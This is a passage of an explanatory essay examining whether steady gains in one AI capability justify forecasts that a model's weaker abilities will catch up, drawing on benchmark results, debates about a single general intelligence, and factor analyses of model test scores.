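# Does steady progress in one AI capability imply that weaknesses will be overcome?

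## What exactly is being inferred?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence often rest on a trend in a single ability. Scores in mathematics or programming have climbed for years, and forecasters conclude that AI systems will also improve at the things they still do badly. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then write prose and code, interpret images and operate other software. A capability is what such a system can do on a stated kind of task under stated conditions, and a system's capability profile is its levels across many abilities. It is easy to overlook the separate question of whether a rise in one part of the profile is good evidence about another part.

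Results from September 2026 show why the question arises. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models on 55 sets of image tasks. GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship model, scored 92.5 on mathematical problems in visual form, where the human reference is 78.7. On microscope and pathology images it scored 23.8, against a human reference of 82.0. The other five models scored between 14.1 and 23.1 on those images. A specialised program reached 57.1, so software can do much better on them than the six models did. Based on the examples they inspected, Rasheed and colleagues suggest that the models can find the right structure, such as a cell nucleus, but then fail to identify its type.

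Those figures describe a model that already has a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). The pathology gap may have shrunk since September, but the newer model's abilities are also uneven. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis released on 25 November, in which nine models wrote code to steer a simulated humanoid robot. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100 and had the robot play a toy piano, but none of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine.

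### Where the word "jagged" comes from

Researchers call a profile like this jagged. The phrase "jagged frontier" goes back to an experiment that Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran in 2023 with 758 consultants. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that consultants who used a language model did much better on tasks within the model's reach, and worse on a task of similar difficulty outside it. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the metaphor to the observation that the line between what the model could and could not automate did not follow how hard the tasks seemed to people. If a smooth curve is drawn through tasks that people find equally difficult, the edge of what the model can do crosses back and forth over it.

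The people in the experiment worked with a 2023 model, and much that lay outside that model's frontier may be well inside today's. The experiment also captured only one point in time, so it cannot show which way the frontier is moving, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

Ethan Mollick, one of the experiment's co-authors, still finds the word useful. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) tried out Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and reports that the unevenness no longer consists of simple errors or invented facts. He asked the model to recreate a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless. The model fixed each fault within minutes once Mollick complained, but it had flagged none of them itself, and he is not sure whether its taste or his instructions were at fault.

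A related phrase, "jagged intelligence", comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI. The Indian Express' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* quotes his 2024 contrast with the human brain, in which many abilities are correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. This may be why it feels natural to infer one strength from another. We can safely assume that a person who wins a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad can read a clock. Google's Gemini Deep Think won gold there in 2025, but VentureBeat (2026) gives its accuracy on a clock-reading test as 50.1%, against roughly 90% for people. Those clock scores date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current models, but they show that an inference that works for people can fail for machines.

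### How models gain abilities, and how researchers measure them

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. A separate program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct word more probable. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes this process and the later training that teaches the model to hold a conversation or follow instructions.

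An important later stage of training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model tries tasks and receives a reward whenever an automatic check finds the result correct, such as when code passes its tests or an answer matches the known solution. The method needs such a check. In The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy points out that programming and mathematics have one, while writing and consulting have no clean measure to train against.

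Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near the maximum, and from then on it can't be used to tell them apart. FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, is an example. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the best models solved fewer than 2% of its problems in November 2024, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a later, revised set in September 2026. Even a model twice as good at mathematics could score at most two points higher on that revised set.

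Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reproduces official results from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in one harness and 70.3% in another. Laurente-Ticong reports that Astra, using physical robot arms, stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts, then in 10 of 10 after engineers changed the control software but not the model. So what looks like a model's weakness can come partly from the software around it.

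A different measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a doubling of the 50% horizon roughly every seven months since 2019, and about every four months for recent models. Forecasters like to extend steady curves of this sort, but this one comes from software and research tasks and doesn't cover physical chores such as laundry.

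### The missing premise

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) describes a proof in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The check succeeded, but people did not yet fully understand the proof, and hours after the announcement the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that observers concluded that a system able to do this can probably also make large improvements to the design and training of AI models. The same newsletter notes that many models are still poor at basic office tasks.

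Set out in full, this kind of reasoning has three lines:

1. Ability A has been improving and will go on improving.
2. If A goes on improving, ability B will reach an adequate level.
3. So ability B will reach an adequate level.

People tend to state the first line and the last and leave out the one between. Without it the conclusion does not follow, because A can improve steadily while B stays flat, or while B improves and then stops short. The Indian Express points out that a pocket calculator could do arithmetic faster than any person but could not replace an accountant. Calculators kept getting faster for decades without replacing accountants.

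Inferring from progress in A that B will improve requires some link between them, and there are four main candidates. A and B may both depend on a single underlying level of intelligence, so that whatever raises one raises the other. They may be distinct abilities, but training on A may also improve B. Developers may notice that B lags and direct money, data and effort at it until it catches up. Or A may include the ability to do AI research, in which case the system or its successors would repair B.

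These are different claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others. If the link is effort, for example, the curve for A is barely relevant, and what matters is whether developers want B badly enough and know how to train for it. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner describes how the AI-research version comes up in conversation. One person lists things that AI does badly, and another replies that this will last only until AI can automate AI research. Toner allows that people who reply this way may be right. But they have to base their confidence on a view about research, which they can't get from a graph of benchmark scores.

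Gusev and Bernal Neira come close to defending the whole inference. They argue that improving models keep bringing new tasks within reach, so a failure is evidence about one model on one date and should prompt a retest on the next model. They answer the objection that the trend may stop by saying that progress has continued past every plateau critics have predicted so far, though a real one could still come. That reply defends line 1. For line 2, they cite old limitations that later systems no longer show. This argument from past weaknesses to present ones may be good, but it does not depend on steady progress in A.

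The argument can be useful without being airtight, because forecasts deal in probabilities. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that A will keep improving and gives the linking premise a 60% chance if it does. The argument then supports the conclusion at 54%. B might still improve for other reasons, so 54% is a minimum, but it is well below the 90% that someone might assume from the trend alone.

### What "overcome" can mean

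Forecasters who say that a weakness will be "overcome" can mean different things. Some mean only that the weak ability will improve. Others mean that it will pass a stated standard, such as the average adult's score or the error rate that a hospital would accept. Still others mean that no ability will trail far behind the rest. To see how these claims differ, suppose that people score 80 on the tests of both abilities, and that three generations of a model score as follows.

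| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability A | 50 | 75 | 98 |
| Ability B | 20 | 28 | 36 |
| A minus B | 30 | 47 | 62 |

Ability B improves with every generation, so a forecast of improvement was right, but the gap between A and B has more than doubled, so a forecast of an even profile was wrong. Whether B is adequate depends on the standard, since its score of 36 clears a bar of 30 but is far below the human score of 80. A has only two points left to gain on its test, so the gap will start to shrink with the next generation even if B keeps gaining 8 points at a time. A careless reader could mistake this for B catching up, when the gap is shrinking only because the test of A has saturated.

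A model can also have an even profile and still perform badly. Morris and colleagues measure jaggedness against a human baseline because people have uneven skills too. On the index they propose, a model that falls equally far below people at everything counts as perfectly smooth. Conversely, a model with scores of 98 and 85 would beat people at both abilities and still be uneven.

Conclusions about AI progress on everyday chores depend heavily on the standard chosen. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that on OpenAI's test of tasks such as shopping and meal planning, GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 49.3% and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scored 80%. That is a large improvement in nine months, though OpenAI built and ran the test itself. ShellBench, a joint project of several organisations, covers similar ground and gives each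 model every task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score there as well, but it succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. The repeated runs measure how reliably a system succeeds on tasks it is able to do, which matters more to someone who wants an assistant to pay the bills than whether it can succeed once in three attempts.

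Professional work can require an even higher standard. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests models on 50 tax assignments and counts an attempt as a pass only if it scores at least 95% on the grading scheme. GPT-6 Astra passes 4.8% of the time, and the best model listed, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8%. The same work might look far better under a more lenient threshold, so whether AI has overcome its weakness at tax depends on how much of the return has to be right.

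The claim that B will eventually reach the human level is different from the claim that it will do so by 2028, and good evidence for the first can be nearly useless for the second. In the invented example, B needs 44 more points, which will take six more generations at 8 points a generation. That is three years if developers release two generations a year, and six if they release one. The estimate depends on B's own rate of progress and on the assumption that this rate holds. A's much steeper curve contributes nothing to it. No failure can refute the undated claim, because its defender can always wait for the next model.

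Toner's position depends on this distinction. She expects AI to stay uneven for some time, and thinks this is compatible with AI eventually surpassing people at most or all things. She quotes Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, who distrusts extending a solid trend to its end point and treating whatever happens on the way as unimportant. Toner would rather ask in what order the capabilities will arrive, and how far apart. If AI can program reliably five years before it can do bookkeeping reliably, then for those five years an accounting firm could automate its software department but would still need its bookkeepers.

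## Is there a single level of intelligence that rises?

A single level of intelligence would be the most direct link between abilities as different as programming and bookkeeping. Several well-known forecasts assume that such a level exists, usually by plotting it as a line on a graph.

### The line from mouse to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, drew one of these lines in 2008. In *My Childhood Role Model*, on Read the Sequences, he says he thinks the everyday scale of intelligence, which runs from "village idiot" to Einstein, is far too short. His own version starts with a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot with Einstein right beside him, and continues a long way to the right. He places the two humans together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so they differ far less in design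 from each other than either does from a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky recalls that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right. As Yudkowsky tells it, they disagreed about the spacing, not about whether there should be a line.

In a TED talk quoted by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the scale to forecast that AI progress would not stop at human level. He expected AI to start from zero and take many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot. Moments later, it would pass the physicist Edward Witten.

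This is a good argument against expecting AI to stop at the human level, since nothing about that level makes it a natural stopping place. But it also implies that machines will pass through the stages in the same order as animals, and they haven't. Bostrom's criterion for mouse-level intelligence is the ability to get around a cluttered environment as well as a mouse does. Language models were passing school exams before most of them had a body that could move around a room. Machines often struggle with what animals do easily, which is known as Moravec's paradox. A defender could reply that the line represents an underlying ability to solve problems, and that particular skills may come in any order. If so, a system's place on the line doesn't tell us which skills it has.

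### School years as a unit of measurement

The best-known recent chart of intelligence as a single rising line is by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, compares GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high schooler. The line continues up to an automated AI researcher or engineer, which Aschenbrenner considers "strikingly plausible" by 2027.

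The chart plots effective compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. Aschenbrenner estimates that computation and algorithms each contribute about half an order of magnitude a year, so together they multiply effective compute by about ten every year. Effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He expects about five more by the end of 2027, and infers that the next jump in ability will be about as large as the one from preschooler to high schooler.

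Toner calls the chart's vertical axis her least favourite of all time, and the chart itself the clearest example of someone expecting AI's unevenness to go away. Her talk also gives an example that no school-year label fits. The best models of late 2024 answered about half the questions on GPQA, a PhD-level science test, but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Toner thinks her three-year-old could probably do that within a year. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar complaint in *AGI by 2027?* when the chart came out. He wrote that GPT-4 did some things better than a smart high schooler and some worse, and that he wouldn't hire it as a lifeguard or to work in a restaurant even if it had a robot body.

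The label "high schooler" rests largely on exams such as the SAT, on which GPT-4 beat most teenagers. When a teenager does well on the SAT, we can infer a good deal about what else they can do. But in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that tests designed for people assume the test-taker hasn't memorised large parts of the internet. When that assumption fails, a high score no longer supports those inferences. The straight line doesn't support them either, because it plots inputs. Extending it gives an estimate of how much effective compute developers will have in 2027, but showing that this amount is enough for a particular job requires a separate argument.

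Aschenbrenner anticipated part of this. He calls the comparison with children "difficult and flawed" and says that GPT-4 is uneven. He argues that the raw intelligence is mostly there but the models are "hobbled", because they lack long-term memory, can't use a computer and have to answer without thinking first. He has some evidence. On a benchmark of real software tasks, GPT-4 alone solved about 2%, but inside an agent harness called Devin it solved between 14% and 23%. On another set of tasks, from the evaluation organisation METR, the bare model scored 5%, and further training, tools and a better harness raised that to nearly 40%. The pretrained model was the same throughout, so much of its apparent lack of ability was due to missing tools, harnesses and further training.

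If he is right, better tools and modest extra training should fix most remaining weaknesses. This has worked in some cases, such as the robot arms, which stood up every bottle once engineers had rewritten the control software. The pathology images look like a harder case, because no missing tool obviously explains why the models misidentify the type of a cell nucleus.

### A formula for the level

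Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the idea of a single level its most precise form in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They went through dozens of informal definitions of intelligence and distilled them into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they wrote it as a sum:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent, π, can be any rule that chooses an action based on what has happened so far. An environment, μ, takes in the agent's actions and gives back observations and rewards, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle run. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so the weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> halves with each extra bit and simpler environments count for more. The large sigma means adding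 up the rewards, each multiplied by its weight. The total, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there are only three environments, with shortest programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Over three generations, an agent improves in the first two, so its total rises, but it never earns anything in the third.

| | Weight | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in environment 1 | 1/2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
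| Reward in environment 2 | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Reward in environment 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal intelligence (weighted sum) | | 0.300 | 0.475 | 0.675 |

The agent's intelligence more than doubles, but the agent remains useless in environment 3. Agents with different strengths can also have the same total score. An agent with rewards of 0, 0.9 and 0.6 would also score 0.300, but it would earn nothing in environment 1, where the first agent does fairly well.

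However, a high enough total can guarantee a minimum score in an individual environment. An agent that scores zero in environment 3 can't total more than 0.75, so an agent with a total of 0.80 must score at least 0.4 there. This guarantee becomes useless as environments get more complex. An environment whose shortest program is 30 bits long has a weight of about one in a billion, so an agent could fail there completely with almost no effect on its total. Any realistic simulation of a hospital or a tax office would need far more than 30 bits.

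The formula helps defenders of the one-level picture show that a single mechanism could in principle serve every environment, if it had unlimited computing power. Hutter had already described an ideal agent, AIXI, that reaches the highest possible total by applying one learning rule everywhere. Real systems may or may not contain anything like such a mechanism. The formula was never meant for forecasting, and nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment.

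### A summary or a cause?

A single number can be informative even if it has no mechanism behind it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* uses the example of two people who score 6 and 4 out of 10 on a maths test. The first is probably better at maths, but calling that person 50% better would be absurd. The essay argues that, similarly, a benchmark roughly ranks AI models by the ability we care about, but the gaps between their scores don't measure the differences in that ability. The time horizon gives an especially strange result. If capability rose in proportion to it, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all the progress in history up to Opus 4.5. A chart of one rising level can therefore show which of two models is probably stronger overall, but not what fraction of the progress needed for a given job either has made.

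People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical dimension, called the general factor, summarises much of the variation. Researchers have argued for a century about what causes this pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates the statistical summary from the claim that a real capacity in the brain produces the pattern. Critics of that claim accept the correlations but explain them by mental processes that several tests share, or by abilities that reinforce one another during childhood. On these accounts, the general factor is a useful summary but not a cause, like a school's average grade. Krakauer adds that language models' scores on different tests might be correlated because of a shared mechanism, because the models learn from much the same text, or simply because later models are better at most things. Only a shared mechanism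 would give us much reason to expect a neglected ability to improve along with the others.

The economist Robin Hanson made fun of the stronger claim in *The Betterness Explosion* (2011). He imagines someone who discovers a grand theory of betterness, uses it to become healthier, richer and better at theorising about betterness, and soon makes everything else better too. The story is silly because better health and better bridges have little in common except that we approve of them. Hanson suspects that "intelligence" is a similar label, for being good at many mental tasks that people get better at through many separate discoveries. Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists the piece among the main ones in Hanson's long debate with Yudkowsky.

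A hostile commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, complained that Hanson had invented a ridiculous idea, that a single mechanism makes tea, cars and planets better, and was using it to attack the idea of a general theory of intelligence. The complaint is partly fair, because Hanson's comparison can't show that intelligence lacks a single mechanism. It does show that things described by the same word don't necessarily share a mechanism.

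Language models provide evidence that Hanson didn't have in 2011. Situational Awareness recounts that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on one objective, predicting the next word, and got a model that could correct grammar, do very basic arithmetic, tell stories and write simple code. According to The Yale Review, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever explains this by saying that a network has to learn about the world that text describes in order to predict the text really well. If that is right, a large group of abilities does have a common cause, unlike improvements in tea and cars, and "betterness" is a poor analogy for them. The explanation is much weaker for abilities that leave few traces in text, such as folding a shirt by feel.

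### Climbing trees to reach the moon

Progress can also stop short of its goal even when everyone agrees on the scale. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked on machine translation in the 1950s, when the field had moved quickly from no translation to poor translation. His colleagues assumed that getting from poor to good translation would be about as hard, but he thought it would be much harder. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen." To see that "pen" means a playpen here, a translator has to know how big boxes and writing pens are, and no program at the time had such information.

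The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus repeated the warning and called the mistake the "first-step fallacy". He describes it as thinking that AI research moves along a continuum with real intelligence at the end, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress towards it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

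The joke works even though it has a single scale, height. The monkey gets closer to the moon with every branch, but it won't arrive, because trees stop growing at around a hundred metres. So a defender of the inference needs more than steady progress on a single scale. They also need some reason to think that the method behind the progress will keep working all the way. A critic needs to say where the method will stop working and why.

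Bar-Hillel tried to do this and was partly right. The hand-written rules of his day did stop yielding progress, much as he expected. But he also concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible, and today's language models easily handle his sentence about the box and the pen. They can do so because they learn the missing knowledge of the world from text, which he did not foresee.

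Mitchell develops the same warning in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), where the first of her four fallacies is that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. She lists systems that people had hailed as first steps towards general AI, including IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3. Deep Blue fits her argument very well. Chess programs have improved steadily in the nearly three decades since it beat the world champion in 1997, and the specialised ones still can't do anything except play chess. GPT-3 fits less well, since its successors now write software and prove theorems. Much more of what a language model learns could be useful for other tasks than the little a chess engine contains, so whether someone commits Mitchell's fallacy depends on the system they are talking about.

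She still holds the broader view, and in The Yale Review she contrasts people and AI in much the same way as Karpathy does. One of her examples is a study by Apple researchers, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as a note that five of the kiwis in a basket were rather small. All the models they tested did substantially worse. Those models are at least a year old, so the study is better evidence that a strong system can fail at a task resembling one it can do than evidence of where current systems fail.

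### How many dimensions?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejects the idea that intelligence lies on a single line. His 2017 essay on The Technium, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, criticizes Bostrom's drawing, which he says treats intelligence like loudness, as something that can simply be turned up. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a blue whale. No one has a scientific way to do this. Squirrels can remember where they hid thousands of acorns, which no human could do, but they are dim in other ways. Kelly concludes that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

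The first half of this conclusion is plausible, but the second doesn't follow from it. If a person scores 60 on each of three unrelated abilities and a machine scores 90, 70 and 61, the machine beats the person at everything, and we can see this without combining the scores into one number. Intelligence can also have many dimensions and still rise in all of them, though a rise in one is not automatically a rise in the rest.

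Kelly's case against a machine that beats us in every area also depends on his argument that engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a general-purpose mind will always lose to specialised ones. The history that the computer scientist Richard Sutton describes in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) looks very different. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built expert human knowledge into their programs, and each time more general methods that used growing computing power overtook those programs.

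This is strong evidence that specialists don't always win, but it doesn't establish that there is a single level of intelligence that rises. Sutton's lesson is about general methods, and a general method can produce very narrow systems. DeepMind used the same AlphaZero algorithm for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network's progress didn't improve the Go network. Sutton's cases mostly support the idea that developers can repair many weaknesses by applying a good general method to each one.

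Kelly's trade-offs are real when resources are fixed. The post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly, argues that the trade-offs constraining human thought do not limit artificial superintelligence. A brain must fit inside a skull and run on roughly the power of a dim light bulb, whereas a developer can build a larger model and train it for longer. A generalist with a thousand times the resources may well beat a specialist, even if it uses them less efficiently. But it sometimes still loses, as the general models did to a specialised program on the pathology images.

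### Skill, and what it costs to acquire

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, distinguished skill from intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). As Krakauer summarises him, benchmarks measure skill, and developers can increase a system's skill with enough training data without giving it any general ability to reason. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much practice it had.

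Suppose that two systems both score 90 on a mathematics test, one after a thousand practice problems and the other after ten million. A company then wants to use one of them for an office task of which it has only a thousand recorded examples. The first system has a good chance of learning the task and the second probably doesn't, but the company couldn't tell them apart by their mathematics scores. The idea of a single rising level of intelligence is most promising if that level is learning efficiency, because a system that learned everything more efficiently would need less practice to overcome any of its weaknesses. The usual progress curves plot test scores instead, and a mathematics score can climb for years while the amount of practice behind it climbs even faster.

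The recent evidence on learning efficiency is hard to interpret. Chollet created the first ARC benchmark to test how systems handle puzzles they haven't seen before. On its interactive successor, ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scored at least 70% in both official harnesses, which makes it hard to argue that models only repeat what they have practised. But the model had enormous amounts of training first, and the score doesn't show how much training a comparable improvement in another skill, such as bookkeeping, would require. Sutskever, who thinks that prediction teaches models about the world, said in the autumn of 2025 that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," as quoted in The Yale Review.

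### What each side would have to show

A small piece of algebra helps to pin down the disagreement. Suppose that abilities A and B each depend partly on a common level, g, and partly on something specific to that ability, s:

$$A = a \cdot g + s_A \qquad\qquad B = b \cdot g + s_B$$

The coefficients a and b measure how strongly each ability depends on the common level. Let a be 1 and b be 0.5. If g rises by 20, then A rises by 20 points and B by 10, and a forecaster who infers progress in B from progress in A will be right. If g instead stays the same and developers add 20 points to s<sub>A</sub> by training heavily on A, then A again rises by 20 points but B doesn't change.

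Someone who argues that progress in A means B will catch up therefore has to show that the gains in A came through g, and that b is large enough for B to reach the required standard in the time available. Evidence that larger pretraining runs improve B without any work aimed at B would strongly support this argument. In these terms, Aschenbrenner's idea of hobbling is the claim that g is already high and that something easily fixed is holding s<sub>B</sub> down.

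A critic has to show that the gains in A were mostly specific to A, or that b is close to zero. Kelly's point that intelligence has many dimensions isn't enough, because B could have many features of its own and still depend heavily on g. Stronger evidence would be that B stayed flat through several generations in which most other abilities improved. The curve for A looks the same whichever side is right, so the evidence has to come from how a wide range of abilities changes across many models.

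## Do scores on different tests rise together?

To study how abilities vary across models, researchers start with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If models that score high on one benchmark tend to score high on the others, then the abilities those benchmarks measure are correlated, at least in those models. Most of the methods for analysing such a table come from psychology, where each row represents a person.

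### From a table of scores to a general factor

The basic tool is the correlation coefficient, r, which measures how closely two columns follow a straight line. A researcher first standardises each column, by subtracting its average from every score and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. A standardised score of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average model, whatever the benchmark. Multiplying each model's two standardised scores together and averaging over all N models gives the correlation between benchmarks A and B:

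$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_{iA}\, z_{iB}$$

Here z<sub>iA</sub> is model i's standardised score on A. r is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 if they have no straight-line relationship. A rank correlation is the same calculation using each model's rank instead of its score.

Models' scores on different AI benchmarks correlate strongly. The research organisation Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

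A correlation of 0.79 is less helpful for prediction than it sounds. A straight-line prediction from one test accounts for 62% (0.79 squared) of the variance (the squared standard deviation) on the other. The typical error is still about 61% as large as it would be from guessing the average every time.

Twelve benchmarks have 66 pairwise correlations, so researchers use principal component analysis to summarise them. The first component is the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most across models, given that the squared weights must add up to 1. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so K benchmarks have a total variance of K, and a component's share of that total is its variance divided by K.

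The calculation is easy when every pair of tests has the same correlation r. No test then deserves more weight than any other, so each gets a weight of 1/√K. The plain sum of the K standardised scores has a variance of K + K(K − 1)r, because each test contributes 1 and each of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs contributes r. The weights divide this by K, which leaves 1 + (K − 1)r, and dividing by K again gives the share:

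$$\text{first component's share} = \frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

If every pair of twelve tests has a correlation of 0.79, the first component accounts for (1 + 11 × 0.79) / 12, or about 81%, of the variance. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) found nearly the same share in a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Across twelve benchmarks, the average rank correlation was 0.79, every pair correlated positively, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. The large share is therefore mostly the average correlation in another form. It also depends on the number of tests. If every correlation is 0.5, the first component's share is 62.5% with four tests but 54% with twelve, so we can't directly compare percentages from studies that used different numbers of tests.

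Factor analysis is a related method that applies the equation from the previous section, A = a·g + s<sub>A</sub>, to every test. When the scores and g are standardised and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between A and B is a times b. Statisticians call these coefficients loadings. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 correlate at 0.81. If a single g can reproduce the whole table of correlations, it is the general factor.

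Even random numbers produce a largest component, so researchers need a rule for deciding which components to keep. In parallel analysis, they generate many random tables the same size as the real one and keep a real component only if its variance is larger than that of nearly all its random counterparts. Zhu's first component had a variance of 9.53, against a threshold of 1.79. The second had 0.91, against a threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept only the first.

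### One large factor, and sometimes a small one

Many studies have found a dominant factor in models' scores on different tests. According to Zhu, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 language models on twelve tests in 2024 and found an average correlation of 0.73 between test scores. Krakauer reports that their general factor accounted for around 66% of the variance in scores. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence, because they found little evidence that the models could reason about new problems without relying on what they had learned.

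*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a similar result for more recent models. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, so the factor accounted for more than half of the variance in scores on each one (0.76² ≈ 0.58).

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) used a more varied set of tests, including some on understanding video and operating a computer. Its first component accounted for only about half of the variance. A weaker second component gave positive weights to tests where a model must carry out long tasks with software, and negative weights to two visual tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions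 of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

This component was only borderline in the parallel analysis, but it is still a useful counterexample to the idea that models differ only in their overall level, because it matches Anthropic's known priorities. The company had concentrated on coding and long tasks, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in much the same data. Claude models did better than their overall level predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

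The number of factors depends partly on the rule for deciding how many to keep. Zhu cites one study that found three factors in 27 tasks and another that found eight in 44 benchmarks. On Zhu's own data, parallel analysis supports one factor, while another statistical criterion supports four. The finding that there is one general factor is therefore much less secure than the finding that the largest factor is much larger than the rest.

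### Newer models are better at most things

Some of the correlation comes from mixing old models with new ones. Suppose developers release two models a year, with the following scores.

| Model | Ability A | Ability B |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 20 | 24 |
| 2023, second | 24 | 20 |
| 2024, first | 50 | 54 |
| 2024, second | 54 | 50 |
| 2025, first | 80 | 84 |
| 2025, second | 84 | 80 |

The correlation between A and B across all six models is 0.99, but within every year, the model that is better at A is worse at B. Both abilities rose over the three years, possibly just because developers worked on both, and the table gives no evidence that improving one helped the other.

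Researchers deal with this by fitting a trend over time to each benchmark's scores and analysing only how far each model is above or below it, which in effect compares models of about the same age. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) adjusted for model size instead of age, using 19 sets of reasoning and language tasks. Without this adjustment, one factor dominated the scores, and Kearns argues that it was largely a proxy for size.

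| Study | Adjustment | What it measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer (19 models, 5 tests) | Release date | First component's share of variance | 90% | 77% |
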